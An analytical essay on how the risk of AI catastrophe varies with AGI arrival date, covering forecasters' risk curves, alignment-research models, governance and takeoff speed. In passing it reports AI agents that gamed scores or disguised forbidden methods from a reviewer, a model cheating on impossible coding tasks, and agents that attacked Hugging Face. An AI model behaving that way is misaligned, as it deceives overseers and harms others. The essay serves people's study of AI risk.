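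A risk curve can fall over time even if slowing AI down wouldn't make it safer, so a falling curve is not by itself an argument for slowing down. Suppose a forecaster believes that half of all possible futures have careful governments, which hold AGI back until 2045 and make companies test it properly, so that the risk is 20%. The other half have careless governments, AGI in 2030 and a 60% risk. The forecaster's curve will fall from 60% to 20%. Now suppose that a fire at a chip factory delays AGI until 2045 in one of the careless futures and changes nothing else. The risk is still 60%, because the government is still careless. Late arrival in this example is good evidence that humanity is being careful, but the extra fifteen years don't reduce the risk.

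The error can also go the other way. In Kokotajlo's weird worlds, AGI in 2042 is more dangerous than it would be in a world where nobody needed a ban, but the years gained by the ban might still have made it less dangerous than building AGI in 2025. A forecaster could therefore assign a high risk to late arrival dates and still be right to support delay.

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* describes how the world could have changed if AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2035. There is a substantial chance that China leads by then, particularly if it can make its own chips. Other companies or a government project may have overtaken today's leading American developers, there may have been a short AI winter, and AI at today's level or better will have had ten years to spread through society. A forecaster who estimates the risk for 2035 by imagining today's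 companies with more time for safety research leaves out most of these changes. Forecasters may also differ on why AGI would arrive late. Lifland told AXRP that his distribution has a long tail partly because he expects growth in computing power to slow a lot in the 2030s, so AGI in 2045 would suggest to him that chips had become the bottleneck, not necessarily that there had been a ban.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long been pessimistic about AI, Max Harms says he thinks humanity is probably safe if it reaches 2050 without handing the planet over to AI or causing some other huge disaster. He concludes that people should push hard to slow AI development. That follows only if delay itself lowers the risk, rather than merely being a sign of lower risk. Harms supports this by saying that researchers are now doing useful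 alignment work on existing models and no longer need more powerful ones to make progress. His 2050 prediction excludes futures with a huge disaster, which could include some of Kokotajlo's weird worlds, so the two men may disagree less than Kokotajlo's 50% for AGI after 2040 suggests.

A forecaster can answer two separate questions for each late arrival date. If you learned that AGI had arrived in 2045, what would you think the risk was? If an accident with no other consequences delayed AGI from 2030 to 2045, how much would the risk change? The risk curve consists of answers to the first question. Arguments about pauses and treaties need an answer to the second, and an account of what the particular pause or treaty would change besides the date.

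### Survival as evidence of a late date

If a forecaster thinks the risk is lower the later AGI arrives, then learning that things went well is evidence that AGI came late. One example combines Kokotajlo's risks from 2022 with the short timeline used earlier, which was not his own.

| AGI arrives | Weight | Conditional risk | Ends in catastrophe | Ends well | Share of the futures that end well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
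| 2025–2030 | 70% | 90% | 63% | 7% | 41% |
| 2030–2040 | 20% | 75% | 15% | 5% | 29% |
| 2040–2060 | 10% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 29% |

Someone with these beliefs has a p(doom) of 83% and gives only a 10% chance to AGI arriving after 2040, but those late arrivals account for 29% of the futures that end well. She could reasonably set a story about how humanity survives in the 2040s, and a listener who took that date as her timeline would think she expects AGI much later than she does. She could also spend much of her career on plans that need twenty years to work while expecting AGI within five, because those plans matter most in the futures where she thinks catastrophe can still be avoided.

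The effect is weaker when the curve is shallow. In Lifland's table, AGI after 2060 has a weight of 38% but makes up 42% of the futures that end well. With a flat curve there is no effect, because survival is equally likely whenever AGI arrives.

A forecaster who wants to prevent a catastrophe can have good reason to prepare for early AGI first, even if her p(doom) is low and she thinks AGI will probably arrive later. Suppose she gives 20% to AGI within five years, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and 80% to later dates, with a 1% risk. Her p(doom) is 2.8%, and 2 of those 2.8 points come from AGI arriving within five years.

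## Estimating how much risk each year of alignment research removes

Lifland and Kokotajlo filled in their risk curves by judgement, as most forecasters have to. People who draw a falling curve usually do so for the reason Kokotajlo gave in Axios' *First look* (2026), that delaying superintelligence leaves more time to solve the problems it raises. This explains why the curve falls but not how steeply. If each year of alignment research removes a tenth of a percentage point of risk, Martin's forty years remove only four points, and his 95% is much easier to defend than if each year removes two points.

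Three simple models estimate how much risk each year of alignment research removes. They are too crude to establish how high the risk is, but they turn a vague belief about research into a curve that we can compare with a forecaster's numbers.

### A straight line

Stephen McAleese's model in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* needs only two inputs, which he estimated in 2022. One is the risk if superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) arrived today, which he put at 50%. The other is how much each year of alignment research lowers that risk, which he put at about one percentage point.

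McAleese got the 50% by looking for an upper and a lower limit. He thought the risk could be 90% or more if nobody had done any alignment work, because an AI with an arbitrary goal would probably seek resources that people need to live. For the lower limit, he used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which assumed that humanity would put serious effort into preventing one. By 2022 researchers had made a limited start, so he picked a number in between and called it very uncertain.

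McAleese considered three influences on the yearly reduction. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, which would make the risk fall quickly at first and then more slowly. The number of researchers was growing, which would speed up the fall, although each person may contribute less in a bigger field. Research also becomes more relevant as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that the systems they experiment on resemble the eventual superintelligence. He guessed that, together, these influences would make the risk fall in a roughly straight line, to near zero after about fifty years.

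On his line, the risk is 46% in 2026, 43% in 2029 and 6% in 2066. Ruth's number is far below the line, while Martin's is far above it. The line also gives a rough estimate of how much a slowdown would reduce the risk. Kokotajlo's co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios that their plan would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. On this line, the nine extra years would lower the risk by nine percentage points.

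The yearly reduction is a guess, and McAleese said that being within a factor of ten was good enough. That is too imprecise for checking a forecaster, though it was reasonable for McAleese, who was comparing AI with dangers such as asteroids, where the risks differ by many factors of ten. If the true reduction is a tenth of a percentage point a year, the risk in 2066 is still about 46%, and if it is ten points a year, the risk reaches zero in 2027.

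The straight line is also questionable. Going from 50% to 49% removes a fiftieth of the remaining risk, while going from 2% to 1% removes half of it, and it would be surprising if both took a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes instead that each year of safety work removes the same share of whatever risk is left:

p(t) = p₀ × (1 − g)ᵗ

Here p₀ is the risk at the start, g is the share removed each year and t is the number of years. If we start from McAleese's 50% in 2022 and set g at 2%, the first year removes one percentage point, as it does on McAleese's line. In 2029 both formulas still give about 43%, but by 2066 Bostrom's gives 21% and McAleese's gives 6%. The choice of formula therefore makes almost no difference to Ruth, but Martin's critics should be careful about which one they use.

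### A race between two dates

Other forecasters think of alignment as a problem that researchers either have or haven't solved when AGI arrives. For them the question is which comes first. Suppose the wait for a sufficient solution averages a years and the wait for AGI averages c years. If the two waits are independent, and each event is equally likely to happen in any year that it hasn't happened yet, then:

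P(AGI comes first) = a / (a + c)

If a is 30 and c is 10, AGI is three times as likely as a solution to arrive in any given month, so it has a 75% chance of arriving first. The formula also works with medians, which forecasters usually quote, because under these assumptions a median is always about 69% of the average, so the ratio of a to c stays the same.

Losing the race doesn't have to mean catastrophe. An AI that nobody has properly aligned might turn out to have harmless aims, or people might keep control of it by other means. Call the chance of surviving unsolved alignment s. There may also be no solution to find, and we can call the chance of that n. The conditional risk is then:

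r = (1 − s) × [n + (1 − n) × a / (a + c)]

The table keeps *a* at 30 years. The second-to-last column adds a 10% chance that no solution exists, and the last column also adds a 40% chance of surviving without a solution.

| Average wait for AGI | AGI first, if a solution exists | AGI first, with n at 10% | Conditional risk, with s at 40% as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 91% | 92% | 55% |
| 10 years | 75% | 78% | 47% |
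| 30 years | 50% | 55% | 33% |

The chance of survival lowers the risk in every row by the same proportion. The chance that no solution exists matters most when AGI comes late, because it sets a minimum risk, which is 6% with these numbers. Later sections work backwards through the formula from Ruth's 1% and Martin's 95% to find what each of them would have to believe.

Each percentage in the table is an average over all the dates when AGI might arrive. If we knew that AGI would arrive in exactly t years, the chance that alignment would still be unsolved by then would be e^(−t/a), which is 90% at three years, 72% at ten and 37% at thirty. The 37% is lower than the table's 50% because a forecaster whose average timeline is thirty years gives AGI a 28% chance of arriving within the first ten. The chance that alignment is still unsolved falls by about 3.3% of its value each year, so the curve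 has the same shape as Bostrom's but starts at 100%.

Independence means that knowing when AGI will arrive wouldn't help you predict when researchers will solve alignment. That is hard to believe, since money, computing power and better AI tools speed up both AGI development and alignment research. Suppose alignment researchers can't finish their work until they have nearly-AGI systems to study, and that from then on they need an average of two more years, while developers need an average of one to reach AGI. AGI then comes first 67% of the time, whether the nearly-AGI systems appear in three years or in thirty, so the years before they appear don't reduce the risk. Max Harms, whose argument for delay came up earlier, thinks researchers can already do useful work on today's models. A forecaster who disagrees with him should have a flatter risk curve.

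Constant rates are no more realistic. They imply that researchers are as likely to solve alignment in the twentieth year, if it is still unsolved, as in the first, whatever anybody has learned in between. If ten years pass without much progress, the forecaster should suspect that her thirty-year average was too optimistic, but under a constant rate the expected wait is still thirty years.

### Counting researcher-years

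A year of research by 10,000 people should achieve more than a year by 1,000, so the third model counts researcher-years. It calculates the total available before AGI from the field's current size and growth rate.

Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment now and the field grows by 25% a year. The field would supply about 11,000 researcher-years over the next six years and about 54,000 over the next twelve. Doubling the time multiplies the labour by almost five, and the field would supply more labour in the twelfth year than in the first six combined. In Ruth's three years, it would supply only about 3,800 researcher-years.

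This helps explain how McAleese could get a straight line. If the field has always grown at 25% a year, the total alignment research ever done doubles about every three years. If diminishing returns mean that each doubling removes the same number of percentage points of risk, the risk falls by the same amount every year.

Research removes the same amount of risk each year only while the field keeps growing. No field grows at 25% a year for forty years, and this one would need about six million researchers by the end. If it stops growing after the twelfth year, at about 11,600 people, the next doubling of the total amount of research takes five years and the one after that takes ten. If research removes one point of risk a year while the field is growing, it then removes about 20 points over Martin's forty years instead of 40, and the risk in 2066 is about 26% rather than 6%.

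The main weakness of this model is that the forecaster has to say how much risk a given number of researcher-years removes, and nobody knows. The model is still useful for catching people who talk about time as if the number of researchers would stay the same.

### Work in parallel and work in sequence

It also matters whether people can divide up the work. A thousand researchers can simultaneously test a thousand possible ways of making a model misbehave. But if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, most of the researchers will have to wait.

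Suppose solving alignment takes 10,000 researcher-years. If people can divide the work freely, the growing field in the example finishes in its sixth year. If the work consists of five consecutive stages that each take two years, the field finishes in its tenth year at the earliest, however many people join. Someone who expects AGI in seven years could therefore be wrong to expect a solution in time, even if the field supplies enough labour.

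AGI is also more likely to come before a solution if the research has to happen in stages. Suppose the thirty-year average wait for a solution consists of three consecutive stages that average ten years each. The chance that AGI comes first rises from 91% to 99% when AGI is three years away on average, from 75% to 88% at ten years and from 50% to 58% at thirty. With AGI three years away, the chance that researchers find a solution first drops from 9% to about 1%, although the average time to a solution hasn't changed.

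Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, calls this effect serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. Serial depth is a reason to start early, but Ord was less certain of it than of anything else in the paper, and the business examples he knew of suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most. If alignment is like those examples, serial depth is a serious problem for Ruth's timeline and a minor one for most others.

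Most of Ord's paper is about why the value of an hour of work depends on when somebody does it. His main reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness. People who work on a distant danger may choose the wrong danger or the wrong approach, or spend years on something that later tools would have made easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. McAleese makes a similar point about relevance.

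Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. Changing the direction of a field helps more before people have gone far in the wrong one, and training is useful for longer if it comes at the start of a career. Recruitment can grow exponentially until most of the people who are easy to reach have joined. Ord thought an hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of labour later. He concluded that people should first concentrate on building the field and choosing its direction, and leave most of the direct research for later decades.

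That advice depended on his timeline. A survey he cited put the median date for human-level AI at 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers, so he expected to have 25 to 35 years. Ruth can't leave the direct research to later decades. But she can see roughly what the dangerous systems will look like, so each of her three years may remove more risk than an average year of Martin's forty. This is a fair objection to simply dividing the difficulty of alignment by the number of years available.

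Ord later added an argument from Owen Cotton-Barratt that people who are unsure when the danger will come should do more direct research early on than Ord's other arguments suggest. If the danger comes sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on it, so each additional piece of direct research will matter more.

### When AI does the research

All of these estimates assume that people do the research. If AI systems can do it, they could complete decades' worth of human work in a year, and Ruth's three years might be enough.

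The best evidence so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, Anthropic and UC Berkeley. The researchers asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to invent ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, power seeking and agreeing with whatever the user believes. Most of the models being trained were small, with two to seven billion parameters.

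For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and posted its score where the others could read it. The score combined three to five public tests and was zero if the model failed to improve on any of them. The agents never saw the test questions and could not copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

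The top-scoring methods improved all ten behaviours on another test the agents didn't know about. The improvements also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always persisted when an automated auditor tried to provoke the bad behaviour in conversation. When the agents worked towards only one public test, their improvements did not generalise, so the researchers' choice to use several tests contributed to the result.

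Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after about six hours of searching on average. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison was unfair. The people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' best score was the highest of roughly 150, some of which were bound to be lucky. The cost difference is easier to trust. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips for training, and the people were paid $150 an hour.

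In an early test on a much larger system, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. After 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65% on an audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Anthropic had already given the unfinished version some training relevant to alignment, and the agent had been trying to raise the model's score on that same audit.

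About 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 attempts involved cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by luck, but in eight cases it tried to disguise a forbidden method from the automated reviewer. None of these attempts produced a method that the study reports.

These results are good evidence that agents can do one kind of alignment research quickly and cheaply, but weaker evidence that the conditional risk will soon fall. The agents had tests that measured their success. No such test exists for a failure that nobody has noticed, and some failures may appear only when an AI works on its own for days, which would make each experiment slow. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They suggest that alignment may progress more slowly than capability because capability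 is easier to measure.

The race formula shows why that difference in speed matters. Suppose AI makes both kinds of research ten times faster. If a was 30 years and c was 10, they become 3 years and 1 year, and AGI still comes first 75% of the time. If capability research speeds up tenfold but alignment research only fivefold, a becomes 6 years and c becomes 1 year, and AGI comes first 86% of the time. So if Ruth justifies a low risk by saying that AI will speed up alignment research, she has to expect it to speed up alignment research more than capability research.

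### Mistakes that nobody notices

The most detailed case against relying on automated alignment research is *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper argues that even if AI agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, they could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, and developers could then release a dangerous system because they believe it is safe.

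Their argument starts from the fact that nobody can directly measure whether a very capable AI is aligned. Researchers can't just release it to see whether it does something terrible, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much the results mean. People are bad at that kind of judgement, and training an AI on their approval teaches it to produce work that looks right to them. The remaining mistakes will be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Some may be mistakes no human would make, such as giving a secret test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model taking it.

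Combining the evidence is also difficult. If ten safety tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in ten million. If all ten miss it only when one shared assumption is false, the chance is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared errors to be more of a problem in research by AI agents than in research by people, because copies of one model have the same training and are likely to have the same blind spots.

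Human research contains errors too. Physicists believed for decades that an ether carried light waves, until experiments and a better theory convinced them otherwise. That error killed nobody, but an error about a superintelligence could, and researchers may not discover it until after the system's release.

This argument describes what could happen but doesn't establish how often it would. Present systems show some warning signs. Bowkis and colleagues cite a developer's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. People can catch most such behaviour today, but that may become difficult as the tasks get harder to check.

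We can easily add false solutions to the race between alignment research and AGI. Suppose automation cuts the average wait for an apparent solution from 30 years to 5, with AGI 3 years away on average. The chance that AGI comes first falls from 91% to 63%. If one apparent solution in three is wrong and nobody notices, the chance of reaching AGI without a real solution is 75%. Automation still helps in this example, but only a little over half as much as it seemed to. It could even make things worse if developers who wrongly believe they have solved alignment take fewer precautions than developers who know they haven't.

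### Time with the finished system

Bostrom also considers research done after AGI exists but before its developers deploy it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" in this period, because researchers can study the actual system and may be able to use its abilities in their work. The gains then slow as the easier problems run out.

In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, 25% a year for the following year, 5% a year for another five years and 2% a year from then on. Starting from a 50% risk, these rates give:

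| Time since AGI became available | Risk if developers deploy it then |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0.3 years | 35% |
| 1.3 years | 26% |
| 6.3 years | 20% |
| 16.3 years | 17% |

The first 1.3 years remove nearly half the risk. Several of Bostrom's scenarios assume that safety work before AGI removes 5% of the risk a year, and at that rate the same reduction would take about thirteen years. If this is right, whether Ruth's developers would wait a year before deploying AGI matters more than whether AGI arrives in three years or ten. Whether they would wait depends on competition and government. The next section covers both, and also how a pause can backfire, for example by creating a hardware overhang.

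Bostrom chose these rates to illustrate his argument and did not measure them. His recommended delays need even more care, because he chose them to give people alive today the longest and best lives, counting the deaths from disease and ageing that a successful superintelligence might prevent. In his simplest model, the best choice is to launch immediately when the risk is 80% and safety work removes only 0.1% of it a year, so someone could accept his advice and still think launching would probably kill everyone.

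A pause also gives developers time to test the system. In Bostrom's version with tests, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 20% of the time, so passing one is weak evidence of whether the true risk is 10% or 20%. In the scenario above, with the starting risk unknown, adding tests lowers the average risk at launch only from 22.9% to 20.6%. Part of the windfall depends on using the new system for safety research, where undetected mistakes would be hardest to rule out. A forecaster who expects the risk to fall quickly once AGI exists should explain how anyone would know it had fallen.

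## Estimating what governance, takeoff speed and hardware do to the effect of time

In the simple models of alignment research, the risk can only fall or level off as AGI arrives later, because the models include little besides research. But before AGI arrives, legislatures also pass laws, chips get cheaper, one company or country overtakes another, and researchers may replace today's AI systems with a different kind. Some of these changes make late AGI safer and others make it more dangerous.

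### Laws and treaties

Governments move far more slowly than AI developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to come into force, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to August 2024, and most of its duties were due to start later. If Ruth is right that AGI is three years away, it will arrive before a law proposed today could come into force at that pace.

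A half-negotiated treaty does little, so governance tends to lower the risk in steps. Suppose a forecaster thinks an international inspection scheme would cut the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 20%, and gives the scheme a 5% chance of existing by 2029, 30% by 2036 and 60% by 2066. Her risk is then 39% if AGI arrives in 2029, 34% if it arrives in 2036 and 28% if it arrives in 2066. It stays well above 20% even after forty years because she isn't sure that governments will ever agree.

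Her doubts are reasonable. In 2023 an open letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither Amodei nor OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed it (The Indian Express, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*). Three years later Amodei (2026) called for slower development himself in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed. President Trump refused and Xi Jinping called the idea a "Cold War playbook", according to the commentator Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That month the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) applauded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. So in three years some executives changed their minds and the two governments may have gained a hotline, but they did not agree on a treaty.

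### Accidents that serve as warnings

Amodei changed his mind partly because of the accident mentioned earlier, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In his September essay, he gives the attack as one of two reasons for slowing down. He thinks a swarm of agents with similar aims and greater abilities could have caused catastrophic damage. His other reason is that AI systems increasingly help to build their successors.

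People can learn from accidents like this only while AI is capable enough to misbehave on its own but too weak to do irreparable harm. That period seems to have started. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. The longer the period lasts, the more warnings people will get. If serious but survivable accidents happen at random once every five years on average, the chance of at least one before AGI is 45% if AGI is three years away and 86% if it is ten years away.

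Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports Google chief executive Sundar Pichai's argument that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent a catastrophe. If he is right, the risk could stay low even on a short timeline, provided people can see the danger growing and have time to act. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet, which would leave little time to learn from the last attack.

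Waiting also produces few warnings if AI stops improving. Thirty years of stalled research followed by a sudden breakthrough might include hardly any relevant accidents. Even after an accident, a company may fix the particular fault and miss the general problem.

### Why late AGI might improve more slowly

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. In the 2027 future, one of today's leading American companies very likely achieves this first, no binding international agreement exists, and capabilities rise rapidly, mainly through better software. In the 2045 future, AI has been part of the economy for years and takeoff is probably slower. Forethought thinks the overall risk of AI takeover is quite likely lower on longer timelines, though it presents the comparison as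 a rough research note.

It gives two reasons to expect a slower takeoff if AGI arrives later. First, a later takeoff is more likely to depend on factories, which take time to build. AI can speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or helping to manufacture more of them, but software improves fastest and developers will probably automate it first. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard or expensive, AGI will take longer both to arrive and to improve afterwards.

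Forethought argues that a slow takeoff matters partly because the most practical defences against takeover use weaker AI systems that people already trust to monitor stronger ones, help train them and contribute to alignment research. If capabilities jump too far from one system to the next, the trusted system may be too weak to notice what the new one is doing.

### Hardware overhang and Altman's argument

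A hardware overhang could instead make takeoff faster if AGI comes late. If the world's stock of computing power for AI doubles every two years and the idea needed for AGI comes ten years later, its inventors can run 32 times as many copies on the first day. They would start with 32,000 AGIs instead of 1,000, and people would not have had the decade they might otherwise have had to get used to the first thousand.

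This requires that something other than a lack of computing power delayed AGI. If AGI is late because developers were short of chips, they will already be using every chip they have.

To combine the two effects, suppose that AGI next year carries a 40% risk, and that late AGI carries a 15% risk if it was late because every step was hard and a 60% risk if it arrives with a large overhang. The curve then falls if overhang accounts for less than about 56% of late arrivals, and rises if it accounts for more. A forecaster who thinks late AGI is more dangerous because of overhang should be able to explain why she expects a missing idea or a ban to cause the delay.

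In 2023 Altman used overhang to argue for building AGI early. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, his post on OpenAI's website, sorted futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many people at OpenAI considered a short timeline with a slow takeoff the safest combination. He expected an early start to leave less spare computing power (the overhang), which would slow the takeoff and give people time to solve safety problems by experiment and to adapt. He also thought coordination would be easier on a short timeline.

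A year later the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise trillions of dollars to expand chip production. This seems to conflict with a plan to reach AGI before chips are plentiful, although chips in constant use aren't an overhang.

The argument's larger problem is that short timelines now seem less likely to bring a slow takeoff. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI helps build the next generation. Better software lets developers get more out of the chips they already own, so takeoff could be fast without any idle hardware. In September 2026 Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This may be consistent with his 2023 post, in which he wrote that leading developers might at some point need to limit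 how fast they increase the computing power behind new models. But anyone who still uses his old argument to defend a rising risk curve has to explain why early AGI would improve slowly.

### Who builds it

The developers who lead in 2045 may be less careful than today's. Forethought thinks China and the United States would be about equally likely to be ahead then. It also points out that many people in AI safety work at or with the current leading companies, and would probably have less influence over a government project or a Chinese one.

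There may also be more developers, since AI gets cheaper to build over time. If each has an independent 5% chance of losing control of a system that could cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two developers and 40% with ten. The risk grows less if careful developers can protect everyone else, and Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI.

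Forethought's appendix estimates the chance that, over roughly the next century, fewer than 20 people end up controlling nearly all the world's resources, assuming that AI itself does not take over. This risk falls and then rises the later AI research is fully automated. One of the appendix's two sets of guesses gives 24% if full automation comes by 2027, 20% by 2035 and 25% by 2045. In the 2027 case, most of the risk comes from a coup in a dominant United States. By 2045 such a coup looks much less likely, but China has an estimated 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, with roughly even odds that this would lead to extreme concentration of power. The second set gives lower risks, which also fall and then rise.

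These figures don't measure the risk of AI takeover, so they belong in a forecaster's p(doom) only if she counts a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI as an existential catastrophe. If she does, her curve could turn upwards after 2035 even though she thinks the risk of AI takeover keeps falling.

### A different kind of AI

Developers first train today's systems on enormous amounts of human writing, and Forethought thinks this gives the systems a deep understanding of human values, which makes it relatively easy to train them to act on those values later. That would probably be much harder with a system that had learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. Superintelligence is more likely to descend from today's systems if it arrives soon than if it arrives in 2045. Forethought calls this the most convincing reason to think shorter timelines are safer, though it still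 expects longer ones to be safer overall.

An AI can understand human values without acting on them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had presumably been trained on plenty of text about hacking and why people object to it. Developers also now give language models a lot of further training by trial and error, which makes them a little more like the StarCraft player.

A paradigm change would also make some earlier research less useful. Amodei writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models were then too simple. If a new kind of AI replaces the present one, today's experiments may look the same way. If the chance of such a replacement is 5% each year, the cumulative chance is 14% within three years and 87% within forty, so this matters far more for Martin's timeline than for Ruth's.

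### Amodei's extra year or two

In the September essay, Amodei asks for little time compared with the gap between Ruth and Martin. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers used it to advance alignment. According to the Indian Express, he wants the time used for better day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and more testing. He also wants the public to have time to debate how society uses AI.

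He proposes to gain the time in three steps. First, companies would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what others decide. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

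To judge how much a year or two could achieve, we need his estimate of the risk. When asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). That might include outcomes from which humanity could recover. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) still cited the figure a year later.

His latest statements don't include a number. In a CNN interview in September 2026, reported in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". He preferred to talk about separate paths, with very low risk on the right one and higher risk on the wrong one. He added that if "we go too slow", the wrong people will be in charge and the risk will again be very high. In November he wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small.

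A delay can't remove more risk than there would have been without it. If r₀ is the risk without the delay and r₁ the risk with it, then:

r₀ − r₁ ≤ r₀

A forecaster who gives a 2% risk without a slowdown therefore can't say that slowing down would reduce it by 5 percentage points.

The limit applies to the risk without a slowdown, which may be higher than the p(doom) a forecaster quotes. Amodei's remarks about paths suggest that his 25% is an average. If he had given a slowdown a 30% chance, with a 5% risk if it happened, the risk without one would have to be about 34% for the average to be 25%. Slowing down would then remove about 29 points of risk, which is more than the 25 he quoted but doesn't contradict it.

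He doesn't say how large a reduction he would call great. Halving the risk in two years would require removing 29% of the remaining risk each year. Several of Bostrom's scenarios, described earlier, assume only 5% a year before AGI, with much faster progress once researchers can study the finished system. Amodei could reply that progress over the next two years will be closer to the faster rate, because current models are, in his words, "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

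Eli Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He doesn't think researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The blogger thezvi adds in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's strategy only makes sense if good operations and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. If alignment needs a discovery that could be decades away, two years of caution will make little difference.

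The proposed measures would also gain much less than a year. In November Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a developer could not use a more capable new model to improve later ones. In Lifland's model, this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by a median of three and a half to five months. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait, which would gain about four weeks if developers kept it up throughout takeoff. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if a two-year delay would halve a 25% risk, four weeks at the same rate would only reduce it to just over 24%, and five months to about 22%.

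### Slowing down and being slow

Each year that developers gain by slowing down may reduce risk more than a year that passes because AGI is hard to build, since researchers have powerful systems to study during a slowdown. But slowing down doesn't make AI harder to improve, so takeoff could be just as fast when the slowdown ends, or faster if chips have accumulated in the meantime.

Competitors can also ignore a slowdown. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) warns that any move to slow American companies risks giving China an advantage. A country that slows down alone falls behind once the delay exceeds its lead. Amodei wants to protect the American lead by restricting exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and by making it harder to steal or copy models. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for the slowdown he wants, so he would pause AI research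 as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a deal with China.

When AGI is late because it is hard to build, everybody has to wait, so nobody gives up a lead by being careful. Takeoff is probably slower too, though researchers may have nothing very dangerous to study until late in the process. Amodei's warning about going too slowly concerns the first kind of delay, so we can't infer from it how dangerous he would consider AGI in 2045 if it had turned out to be hard for everyone.

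### Dangers that don't come from AI

The longer AGI takes, the more years humanity is exposed to nuclear war, pandemics and asteroids. Some people would like AGI sooner because it might help with these dangers, but the dangers don't belong in an AI p(doom). A war without any AI involvement that ended civilisation in 2040 would add to the probability that AGI never arrives, but it wouldn't change the conditional risk, which only covers futures where AGI arrives.

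A forecaster can therefore have a falling risk curve and still prefer early AGI. Suppose she thinks the conditional risk is 30% for AGI built now and 29% for AGI built in twenty years, and that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year. Waiting twenty years adds a risk of about 2% from those dangers, so her total risk rises from 30% to 30.4%. If she says that delay is dangerous, a listener could easily think, wrongly, that she expects later AGI to be harder to control.

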